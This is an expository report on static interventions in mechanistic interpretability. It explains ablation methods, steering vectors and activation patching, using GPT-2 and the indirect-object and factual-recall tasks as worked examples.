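# Static interventions on neural networks: what they reveal about causal mechanisms, and their limits

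## What a static intervention on a neural network is

A static intervention on a neural network is an experiment in which a researcher overwrites the value produced by some internal part of a trained model, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The experiment is static if the researcher decides in advance which part to change, what to put in its place, which inputs to run and how to score the result. Such experiments are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms what happens inside trained networks. Researchers use them to support claims such as "this part of the language model keeps track of names", and how well they support a claim depends on the design of the experiment.

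### The network as a known computation

Training fixes a network's weights, which number in the hundreds of millions even in small language models. After that the network is a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one before. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the chain as

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}), \qquad y = a^{(L)},$$

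where $x$ is the input, $a^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers (the activations) that layer $l$ produces, and $y$ is the output after $L$ layers. The same input gives the same numbers every time. (A chatbot's answers vary because a separate step draws words at random from the network's output.) Anyone who holds the weights can print every intermediate value.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since its weights and functions account for everything it does. But nobody can use hundreds of millions of multiplications as an explanation. Researchers want a shorter account, in terms of names, grammar or topics, that still matches the arithmetic, and they use interventions to test whether it does.

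Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one word puts weights on that word and the earlier ones, and brings over a transformed mixture of what the stream holds there. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately, passing the vector through a bank of simple units, the neurons. If $x_i$ is the stream when it reaches attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is that layer's $j$-th head, the attention step is

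$$x_i \;\longrightarrow\; x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i),$$

and the MLP layer adds its output in the same way. At the end, a normalisation step and one last matrix turn the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from known sources, and a researcher can replace one contribution with another. A component is any part whose contribution can be replaced this way, whether an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space.

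A lot of the detailed evidence comes from one model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a residual stream of 768 numbers per position, and about 124 million parameters. It is tiny by 2026 standards, and findings about it may not carry over to larger models.

### The running example

A task that recurs throughout this literature is indirect object identification, named by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task is to predict which of two names in a sentence is not the subject of the last clause. For example, a competent reader continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues built test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and items at random.

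The main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The average probability of the right name is still only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name.

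The gap between those figures is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John, so it leaves the logit difference unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason. Contributions to the stream add up, so a component can shift the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also rise because the logit for "John" falls, not because the one for "Mary" rises. If the network initially gives the wrong name the higher logit, damage that flattens its predictions can look like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

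### Setting a value and rerunning the rest

Take one attention head, working at the final word "to". The researcher first runs the sentence untouched and notes the logit difference. On a second run of the same sentence, at the point where the head would add its vector to the stream, the researcher adds a different vector, for instance all zeros. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered stream. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as

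$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid X = x).$$

Here $m$ is the score, $V$ is the component, $v$ is its normal value on input $x$, and $v'$ is the value the researcher imposes. The "do" notation means that the researcher set the value instead of letting the network compute it. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2.5, the effect on that sentence is 1.

A researcher can run a neural network on the same sentence with and without an intervention and compare the two outcomes, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Medical trials have to compare groups, because a patient who took drug A cannot also have taken drug B instead. Joshi and colleagues, however, hold that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody ran remain largely unverifiable without controlled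 supervision. The two positions conflict less than it seems, because the researcher can run the missing case when the component and its new value are specified. The difficulty returns when the question is about a human concept ("what if the model had judged this request harmful?"), since nobody knows exactly which activations would amount to that change.

The older alternative to intervening is probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of the subject, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but Vig and colleagues observe that it may be there by coincidence and the network may never use it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Activations at one layer might predict refusal accurately without affecting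 it, because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that influences both. Researchers can test for this by overwriting the activations, which will leave the refusals unchanged if the activations play no part in them. In practice, a probe can reach high accuracy even when pushing activations along the probe's direction fails to change behaviour reliably.

### From lesions to mediation analysis

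Neurologists have used this logic since long before neural networks existed, inferring what a region of the brain does from what patients lose when injury destroys it. In the textbook case, from 1861, Paul Broca connected a patient's loss of speech with damage in the left frontal lobe.

Early researchers hardly needed interventions to study trained networks. Mueller and colleagues start their history in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the backpropagation algorithm and interpreted their networks by inspecting each weight and activation. Others pruned networks until they were small enough to interpret. Both approaches failed as networks grew, and for much of the 2010s researchers relied on visualisation and then on probes. Interventions on neurons became common from about 2017. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky forced neurons on or off in models of word meaning, and Bau and colleagues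 changed what image generators drew by editing specific neurons.

Vig and colleagues made the procedure systematic in 2020 by borrowing causal mediation analysis from statistics. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a network, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and they define the total effect as the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. To find how much of this effect runs through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it takes in the "man"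 sentence, then measured the change in the ratio. They could also isolate the effect that bypasses the neuron by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

### Two senses of "static"

Neighbouring fields use "static" in two senses, one of which concerns how interventions are planned. In causal discovery, where the aim is to learn which variables cause which, *FOCUS* (2026) distinguishes non-adaptive designs, which select all interventions in advance, from adaptive designs, which select them using the outcomes of earlier experiments. A static intervention, in the main sense, is part of a non-adaptive design.

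The other sense of "static" concerns the value the intervention sets. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a static intervention as one that applies the same constant to every unit in a study, and a dynamic intervention as one that depends on the unit's history. *Estimating the Comparative Effectiveness of Feeding Interventions*, a study of children in intensive care, has simple examples. "Never feed" is static. "Feed from day 3" is also static because, although the treatment changes over time, it doesn't depend on any fact about the child. "Feed on each day without mechanical ventilation" is dynamic.

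For networks, the second distinction is between writing in the same vector for every sentence and writing in a vector that depends on the sentence. Geiger and colleagues draw a related distinction between hard interventions, which fix a variable to a constant, and soft ones, which replace its mechanism with another function. The two don't match exactly, because any imposed vector is constant within a single run, and you have to compare runs on many inputs to see whether it varies. To keep the two senses of "static" apart, this report uses "static" and "adaptive" for the plan from here on, and "constant" and "input-dependent" for the value.

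All four combinations of the two distinctions occur. The simplest is a static plan with a constant value, such as setting each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to zero, one at a time, on a list of sentences chosen beforehand.

Vig and colleagues' scan of the same 144 heads is also static, but its values are input-dependent. For a sentence such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the researchers gave each head in turn the attention weights it would have had with "he" in place of "she". Those weights differ from sentence to sentence, but the researchers fixed the rule for producing them before the scan began.

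An adaptive plan can also use a constant replacement value. ACDC is an automated search for the connections that a task depends on, and in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran one version that used zeros as the replacement value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the search works back from the output to the input, one connection at a time. It discards connections whose removal barely changes the output. The search is adaptive, even though its order is fixed, because each later test runs on a network that is already missing the connections discarded earlier.

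Vig and colleagues also provide an example of the last combination, adaptive with input-dependent values. Besides testing heads one at a time, they built a set greedily, adding at each step the head that contributed most on top of those already chosen. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

Real studies mix these types. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences from the same template, so the replacement value was constant within a template but varied between templates. Their search was adaptive because they looked first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on backwards. Each sweep within that search was still a static experiment with its own targets and score.

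### What a static plan has to declare

A static plan has four parts. In the running example they could read as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | One attention head, at the last word of the sentence |
| Replacement rule | The head's average output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names |
| Inputs | Sentences from the 15 templates, with names, places and items drawn at random |
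| Score | Logit difference, right name minus wrong name |

If any of them is vague, the result is vague too. A head that matters at the last word may have no effect elsewhere in the sentence, and a result on these templates is not evidence about sentences with three candidate names.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts the parts together in one expression. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution the inputs come from, and $\Pi$ the intervention distribution, the rule by which the experiment draws its interventions (target and imposed value together). If $Y(X, I)$ is the score on input $X$ under intervention $I$, the experiment estimates

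$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,],$$

and the reported number is the average of $Y$ over the runs the researcher carried out. When the plan tests a single head with a single rule, $\Pi$ puts all its weight on one intervention. A sweep over 144 heads usually gives 144 such averages, one per head. Many studies, though, average over interventions as well as inputs, and then the choice of $\Pi$ can decide the outcome.

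One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the swap rate can affect the result. It tested whether a pruned copy of a small handwritten-digit classifier, which kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, still worked like the original. Asiaee took pairs of images, swapped the activations of a random selection of the retained units between them in both networks, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The networks and the pruning were the same in both tests. Without the swap rate, readers could not tell from either figure whether the copy was good.

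### Necessary, sufficient, or playing a role

Two of the claims researchers draw from these experiments are that a component is necessary for a behaviour and that it is sufficient. They call a component necessary if overwriting it in a run that shows the behaviour breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if putting its proper value into a run that lacks the behaviour restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If either of two heads can do a job alone, each is sufficient but not necessary. If the job requires both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient.

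"Sufficient" also means less here than in ordinary speech, because the restored head does not produce "Mary" alone. The rest of the network still contributes whatever the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the sentence calls for a name. Both claims are specific to the inputs, replacement rule and score used in the experiment. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues accept that a successful intervention supports the claim "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions", but not the claim "this is the refusal mechanism", because other places in the network might pass the same test.

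The third kind of claim gives the component a role, such as "this head copies the name it attends to into the output". Most people want this kind of claim from interpretability, but a drop in the logit difference is weak support for it because many different roles would produce the same drop. The head might carry the name itself, or it might carry a signal that affects where a later head attends. It might also do nothing specific to names. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of a network can come to depend on a component's average output as a kind of fixed offset. Zeroing such a component removes the offset and can disrupt the prediction, so a head with no information about Mary or John could still look necessary for choosing between them.

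## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

Zeroing a head removes both its fixed offset and its information about the input, but other replacements separate the two. Researchers mainly use five replacement values: zero, the component's average activation, a noisy version of its activation, its activation on another input, and a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible. These can give very different results for the same head.

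Below, $A(x)$ is the value a component produces on input $x$, $\tilde a$ is the value the researcher substitutes for it, and $X'$ is an input drawn at random from a reference set, independently of $x$.

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets $\tilde a = 0$. It measures how the network performs without the component's output, so it is the right experiment for someone who plans to delete the component, for instance to make the model smaller. It is a poorer guide to the information the component carries, because zero is not necessarily neutral for later layers and the component may never output it in normal use. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero can then act as a strong and unusual signal to those layers.

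Mean ablation writes in the average activation over the reference set:

$$\tilde a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')].$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares zero ablation and mean ablation by splitting the activation into its average and a deviation from it, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so it tests whether the output depends on how the component's activation varies from input to input.

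That makes the choice of reference set part of the experiment. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the set. If every reference sentence comes from the Mary-and-John templates, a head's average output may still signal that a name comes next, because every sentence has a name in that position. Using an average over ordinary web text would probably remove that signal too.

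The average can also leak information about a single input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged activations separately at each word position across sentences of different lengths. Only the longest sentence had a word at the last position, so the average there would have been that sentence's own activation. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

The choice between zero and the mean sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeats of the same test. Ablating five random heads lowered the score by about 6%. The choice mattered more in *Thinking Sparks!*, which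 studies models trained further for reasoning. Under the practical versions of mean ablation, removing a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing a set linked to the base model. Because this test did not distinguish the two sets, the study used zeros and limited its claim to necessity "under complete removal".

Researchers can also zero the wrong numbers. In GPT-2 small, each attention head produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the 12 heads' outputs into a list of 768, multiplies it by a matrix that mixes the heads, and adds the result to the residual stream. To silence one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after it, which removes part of the combined output of all 12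 heads. On a task of completing a repeated word sequence, the effects of the two versions across the model's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Noise and resampling

Noise ablation disturbs the activation without replacing it completely. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as

$$\tilde a = A(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

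where the noise enters through the input. A simpler variant adds it directly to the activation. Either way, the experiment measures how sensitive the output is to the component's exact value. Li and Janson class this as partial ablation, because the noisy value still depends on $x$ and some information gets through. A small effect may therefore mean only that $\sigma$ was small, while a large $\sigma$ can push the activation far outside its usual range.

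Resample ablation writes in the component's activation on another input:

$$\tilde a = A(X').$$

Resampling replaces an activation with its value on another input, which shows whether the output depends on the original input's value. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled of the four methods, because the component does produce each replacement value on some input, but it requires many samples. They replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from 15 other prompts. The replaced layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer fell to about zero on average, but the results of individual replacements varied substantially.

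A resampled value also adds information of its own. If a head passes on "Mary", and the researcher replaces its output with the one it gives for a sentence about Lucy and Tom, the network loses the signal for Mary and receives a false one. Li and Janson call the loss deletion and the false signal spoofing. Suppose a network classifies inputs under two equally common labels, depends entirely on one component, and gives the right label a probability of 99%. Deleting the component's information should leave each label at 50%. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, is then about 0.64. Resampling leaves the probabilities unchanged in the half of cases where the new value comes from an input with the same label. In the other half, it gives the wrong label a probability of 99%, and the divergence is about 4.5. The average is about 2.25,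 more than three times the divergence from deletion.

### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation and resample ablation both involve an average over the reference set, but they take it at different points. If $Y(x, a)$ is the score on input $x$ with the component set to $a$, the two methods compute

$$\text{mean: } \; Y\big(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')]\big), \qquad \text{resample: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, A(X'))\big].$$

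Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once, while resampling runs the network once per replacement and averages the scores. The results agree if the score is a linear function of the activation. This may be roughly true for a head in GPT-2's last layers, whose output reaches the logits with little further processing. The results can differ widely for an early head, because its output passes through many nonlinear layers.

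A component might output $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, while the next layer uses only the square of that output, which is always 1. Zero ablation changes the square to 0, an effect of size 1 on every input. Mean ablation has the same effect because the component's average output is 0. Resampling replaces the output with either $+1$ or $-1$, so the square is still 1 and there is no effect. Adding zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the square by $\sigma^2$ on average, so the size of the effect depends on the variance the researcher chose.

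The component gives the next layer no information about the input here, because the square of its output never changes. But the next layer does need a value of size 1. Zero and mean ablation do real damage, entirely because they insert a value the component never produces. A researcher who concluded from this damage that the network uses the sign would be wrong. Resampling avoids that mistake, but it does not reveal that the layer depends on the constant size.

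### Fitting the constant

Li and Janson's optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They ask how well the network could have done on the task without the component's information, and choose the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the network's normal output, $M_A(X, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the same procedure takes up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

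In the squared example, the best constant is either $+1$ or $-1$, and both give zero loss. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the average, 0, would not find either one, because the gradient there is zero. In practice, a small sampling error in the average would be enough for gradient descent to start moving.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller effect than $a^*$. Such a replacement is in effect a random draw among constants, and the average loss over the draws can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. We should therefore expect optimal ablation to give smaller effects than zero, mean or resample ablation, but we need experiments to measure how much smaller. Li and Janson tested all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They also ran counterfactual ablation, which depends on the input because it takes the activation from the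 same sentence with different names. They regard it as perhaps the best earlier measure of deletion where a suitable second sentence exists.

| Replacement | Average effect (loss) | Optimal effect as a share of it, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
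| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the effect of zeroing disappears when a better constant is used. Li and Janson attribute all of this difference to spoofing. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give similar results for most components, but their averages differ by a factor of eight, so their results must differ greatly for a minority of components.

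They applied the method to three other problems. The first was comparing circuits for the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to finish "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The second was factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Adding noise to the subject's words lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and using a fitted constant instead lowered it to 8.7%. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with at most 20.2% with noise, and the useful layers stood out more clearly. The third was predicting a model's final output from its middle layers. Holding the later attention layers at fitted constants gave better predictions than the tuned lens, a linear map trained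 for this purpose.

The main objection to optimal ablation is that fitting the constant may understate the importance of the component it replaces. Li and Janson concede that the constant may activate mechanisms the network didn't previously use for the task, although they think a network is unlikely to have many such unused mechanisms for a complex task. The constant is also fitted on the task's own sentences, so like a task-specific average it can carry information they all share.

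Researchers also disagree about what should count as importance. Suppose two heads both pass on "Mary", and either is enough. If a researcher makes one pass on "Lucy" instead, the network receives conflicting signals and may do badly. Resampling then correctly shows an effect because the network uses that head's output, while optimal ablation correctly shows almost none because the other head is enough.

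### Adding a vector at a set strength

Steering leaves the activation in place and adds a vector to it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at some layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. The shift is constant, though the activation that results still varies with the input. As a probe of the network, steering tests whether moving along a direction changes the behaviour. It does not test whether the network needs that direction.

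A dose-response curve plots the behaviour against $\alpha$. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out its shape for a simplified network whose logits are a linear function of $h$ and which has learned its training data perfectly. In that network, steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

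Here $c$ is the context, and $M(z)$ measures how much more likely $z$ is, on a log scale, after examples that show the concept than after examples that don't. As $\alpha$ increases, a token gains probability while its $M(z)$ is above the probability-weighted average of $M$. Increasing $\alpha$ also raises that average, because it shifts probability to tokens with a high $M$. Once the average passes a token's $M(z)$, that token's probability starts to fall, so only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak first, which leaves a range of values of $\alpha$ where the concept is prominent and the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven language models.

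For the concept as a whole, the theory predicts an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the context. It also predicts that the average loss on the training data has zero slope at $\alpha = 0$. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) suggests that other averages in which opposite changes cancel may also be flat there. Such a score can therefore start flat even when the direction has an effect, so a signed score such as the logit difference is safer.

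Measured curves vary more than this. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports responses close enough to linear that a single slope summarises each. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three shapes. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength and then dropped sharply. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths before the model settled into a different behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user without replacing it with another action. A test at one strength could not have distinguished these cases, and a score that only counted questions to the user would have made the last look like successful control.

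*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors above a certain strength made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese text describing the emotion, which is another reason to read the outputs as well as the scores. An effect that appears only near the point of collapse is weak evidence about normal operation, since the activations there may be far from natural ones. The right strength also differs between vectors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a uniform strength in Llama-3.3-70B produced gibberish for some features and was too weak for others.

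### Why one vector fits some inputs and not others

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested fixed vectors for 36 behaviours on the 2023 model Llama2-7B-Chat. They scored each test question by the logit difference between an answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the questions the vector moved the model away from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

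Steering effects vary between prompts largely because of how the vector is computed. It averages the differences between the two activations across the training questions. This average suits nearly all the differences if they point in roughly the same direction, but may suit few if they are scattered. Braun and colleagues found that agreement among the differences predicted both a larger effect and fewer reversals. A vector can also pick up the wrong property. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the way a question presented the matching answer explained a large part of the variation between examples. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, even a well-chosen vector can work unevenly because the peak shifts with the context, so a strength that is right for one prompt can be past the peak for another.

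Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is the only one that represents a behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosine similarity between pairs (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

One response is to let the shift depend on the input. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, use contrasting examples only to choose which elements of the activations to change. On a new input they rescale those elements:

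$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M),$$

where $M$ is now a mask with 1 for the chosen elements and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\delta$ sets the strength. On seven multiple-choice tasks, Llama2-7B-Chat scored 64.85% on average without steering and 68.42% with a fixed vector. Rescaling attention-head outputs gave 70.08%. Rescaling neurons gave only 67.24%, and rescaling the hidden states between layers 66.14%, both below the fixed vector. So adapting to the input helped only in some parts of the network. The comparison doesn't isolate the adaptation either, because the method also restricts the change to selected elements, while the fixed vector changes all of them.

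Input-dependent steering may control a model better, but its results are harder to interpret. A fixed vector tests one direction, whereas rescaling amplifies whatever the chosen elements already hold, which can differ between inputs. A better score therefore doesn't show that the elements represent any one concept. Wang, Yang and Peng also chose the number of elements and the strength by trying many settings, so that part of their plan was adaptive.

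### When a replacement shows that a component is needed

A drop in performance supports a claim of need under different conditions for each method.

| Intervention | What a drop supports, and when |
|---|---|
| Zero | The network needs the component to write something. It supports a need for information about the input only if later layers treat zero as neutral. |
| Mean | The network needs the component's variation across the stated reference set, provided the average is close to values the component really produces or later layers respond roughly linearly. |
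| Noise | The network needs the component's value to within about the size of the noise, provided the noisy values stay in the natural range. |
| Resample | The network reads the component's value, given enough samples. It supports need only if a neutral constant also does damage. |
| Optimal | No constant can do the component's job on this task, provided the search found the best one and the drop holds on new inputs. |
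| Steering | Moving along the direction can harm the behaviour. It doesn't support a claim of need at any strength. |

A researcher can test whether a network depends on a direction in activation space by holding the activation's component along that direction constant and leaving the rest unchanged. Li and Janson describe a version that uses a fitted constant.

Results that show no effect carry over between methods more easily than results that show one. If zero, mean or resample ablation barely changes the output probabilities on any input, the best constant must preserve them at least as well, so the network does not need the component's information on those inputs while its other parts are intact. This doesn't follow from noise ablation, which leaves some of the information in place, or from an average logit difference, because gains on some sentences can cancel losses on others.

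## Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. The two runs use inputs that differ only in the property under study, so any change in the output comes from that property. The counterfactual ablation in Li and Janson's comparison is one form of activation patching.

### Three runs and a recovery score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the usual design as three runs.

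1. In the clean run, the network processes a prompt that shows the behaviour, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that doesn't show the behaviour.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If $m$ is the score, the recovery is

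$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score completely.

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, where the right answer is "John". The score in all three runs is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and that copying in one head's clean output raises it to −2.1. Then

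$$R = \frac{-2.1 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{1.4}{7} = 0.2.$$

The head restored a fifth of the difference. "John" was still the more likely name, but by a factor of about 8 instead of 33. A score that recorded only which name was more likely would have shown no effect.

Recovery can rise above 1, or fall below 0 if the patch pushes the network further towards the wrong answer. It also becomes unstable when the corruption barely changes the score, because the denominator is close to zero. Restoring the last layer's residual stream at the last word must give a recovery of exactly 1, which is a useful check on the code.

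### Causal tracing of factual recall

Causal tracing is the best-known early use of this design to study facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to study where a model retrieves facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly, and it gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%.

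Their corrupted run used the same prompt with Gaussian noise added to the starting vectors of every token in the subject ("The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten noise samples. The average probability of the right answer fell to 8.47%, and they report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

They then restored the residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time, let the later layers compute as usual, and recorded how much probability came back. Recovery was largest in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the single vector at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, about 47%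 of the loss.

Meng and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the MLP and attention layers. Restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the best group of MLP layers recovered 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

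In a further test, they restored the residual stream at the subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as it had without the freeze. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in the upper layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. These results do not establish where to edit a fact.

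Individual prompts can differ from the averages. To recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, for example, the model relied on the token "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". The MLP result also describes the effect of restoring ten layers together, not the effect of the centre layer alone. Zhang and Nanda compared patching a group of MLP layers together with patching each layer separately and summing the effects. The peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high when groups of three, five and ten layers were patched together. The layers in a group may have a joint effect that no single layer has, and restoring them all also blocks corrupted information from passing between them.

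Meng and colleagues also found the two sites in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although early attention layers mattered more in these models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed the pattern in GPT-J on 501 facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in all four models it traced. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models among them, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But all of these studies corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the noise shapes the result.

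### Adding noise or swapping words

Zhang and Nanda tested this by comparing noise with token swapping, which replaces the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored MLP activations at the last subject token in groups of five neighbouring layers. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. With swapping, the peak was hard to see, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

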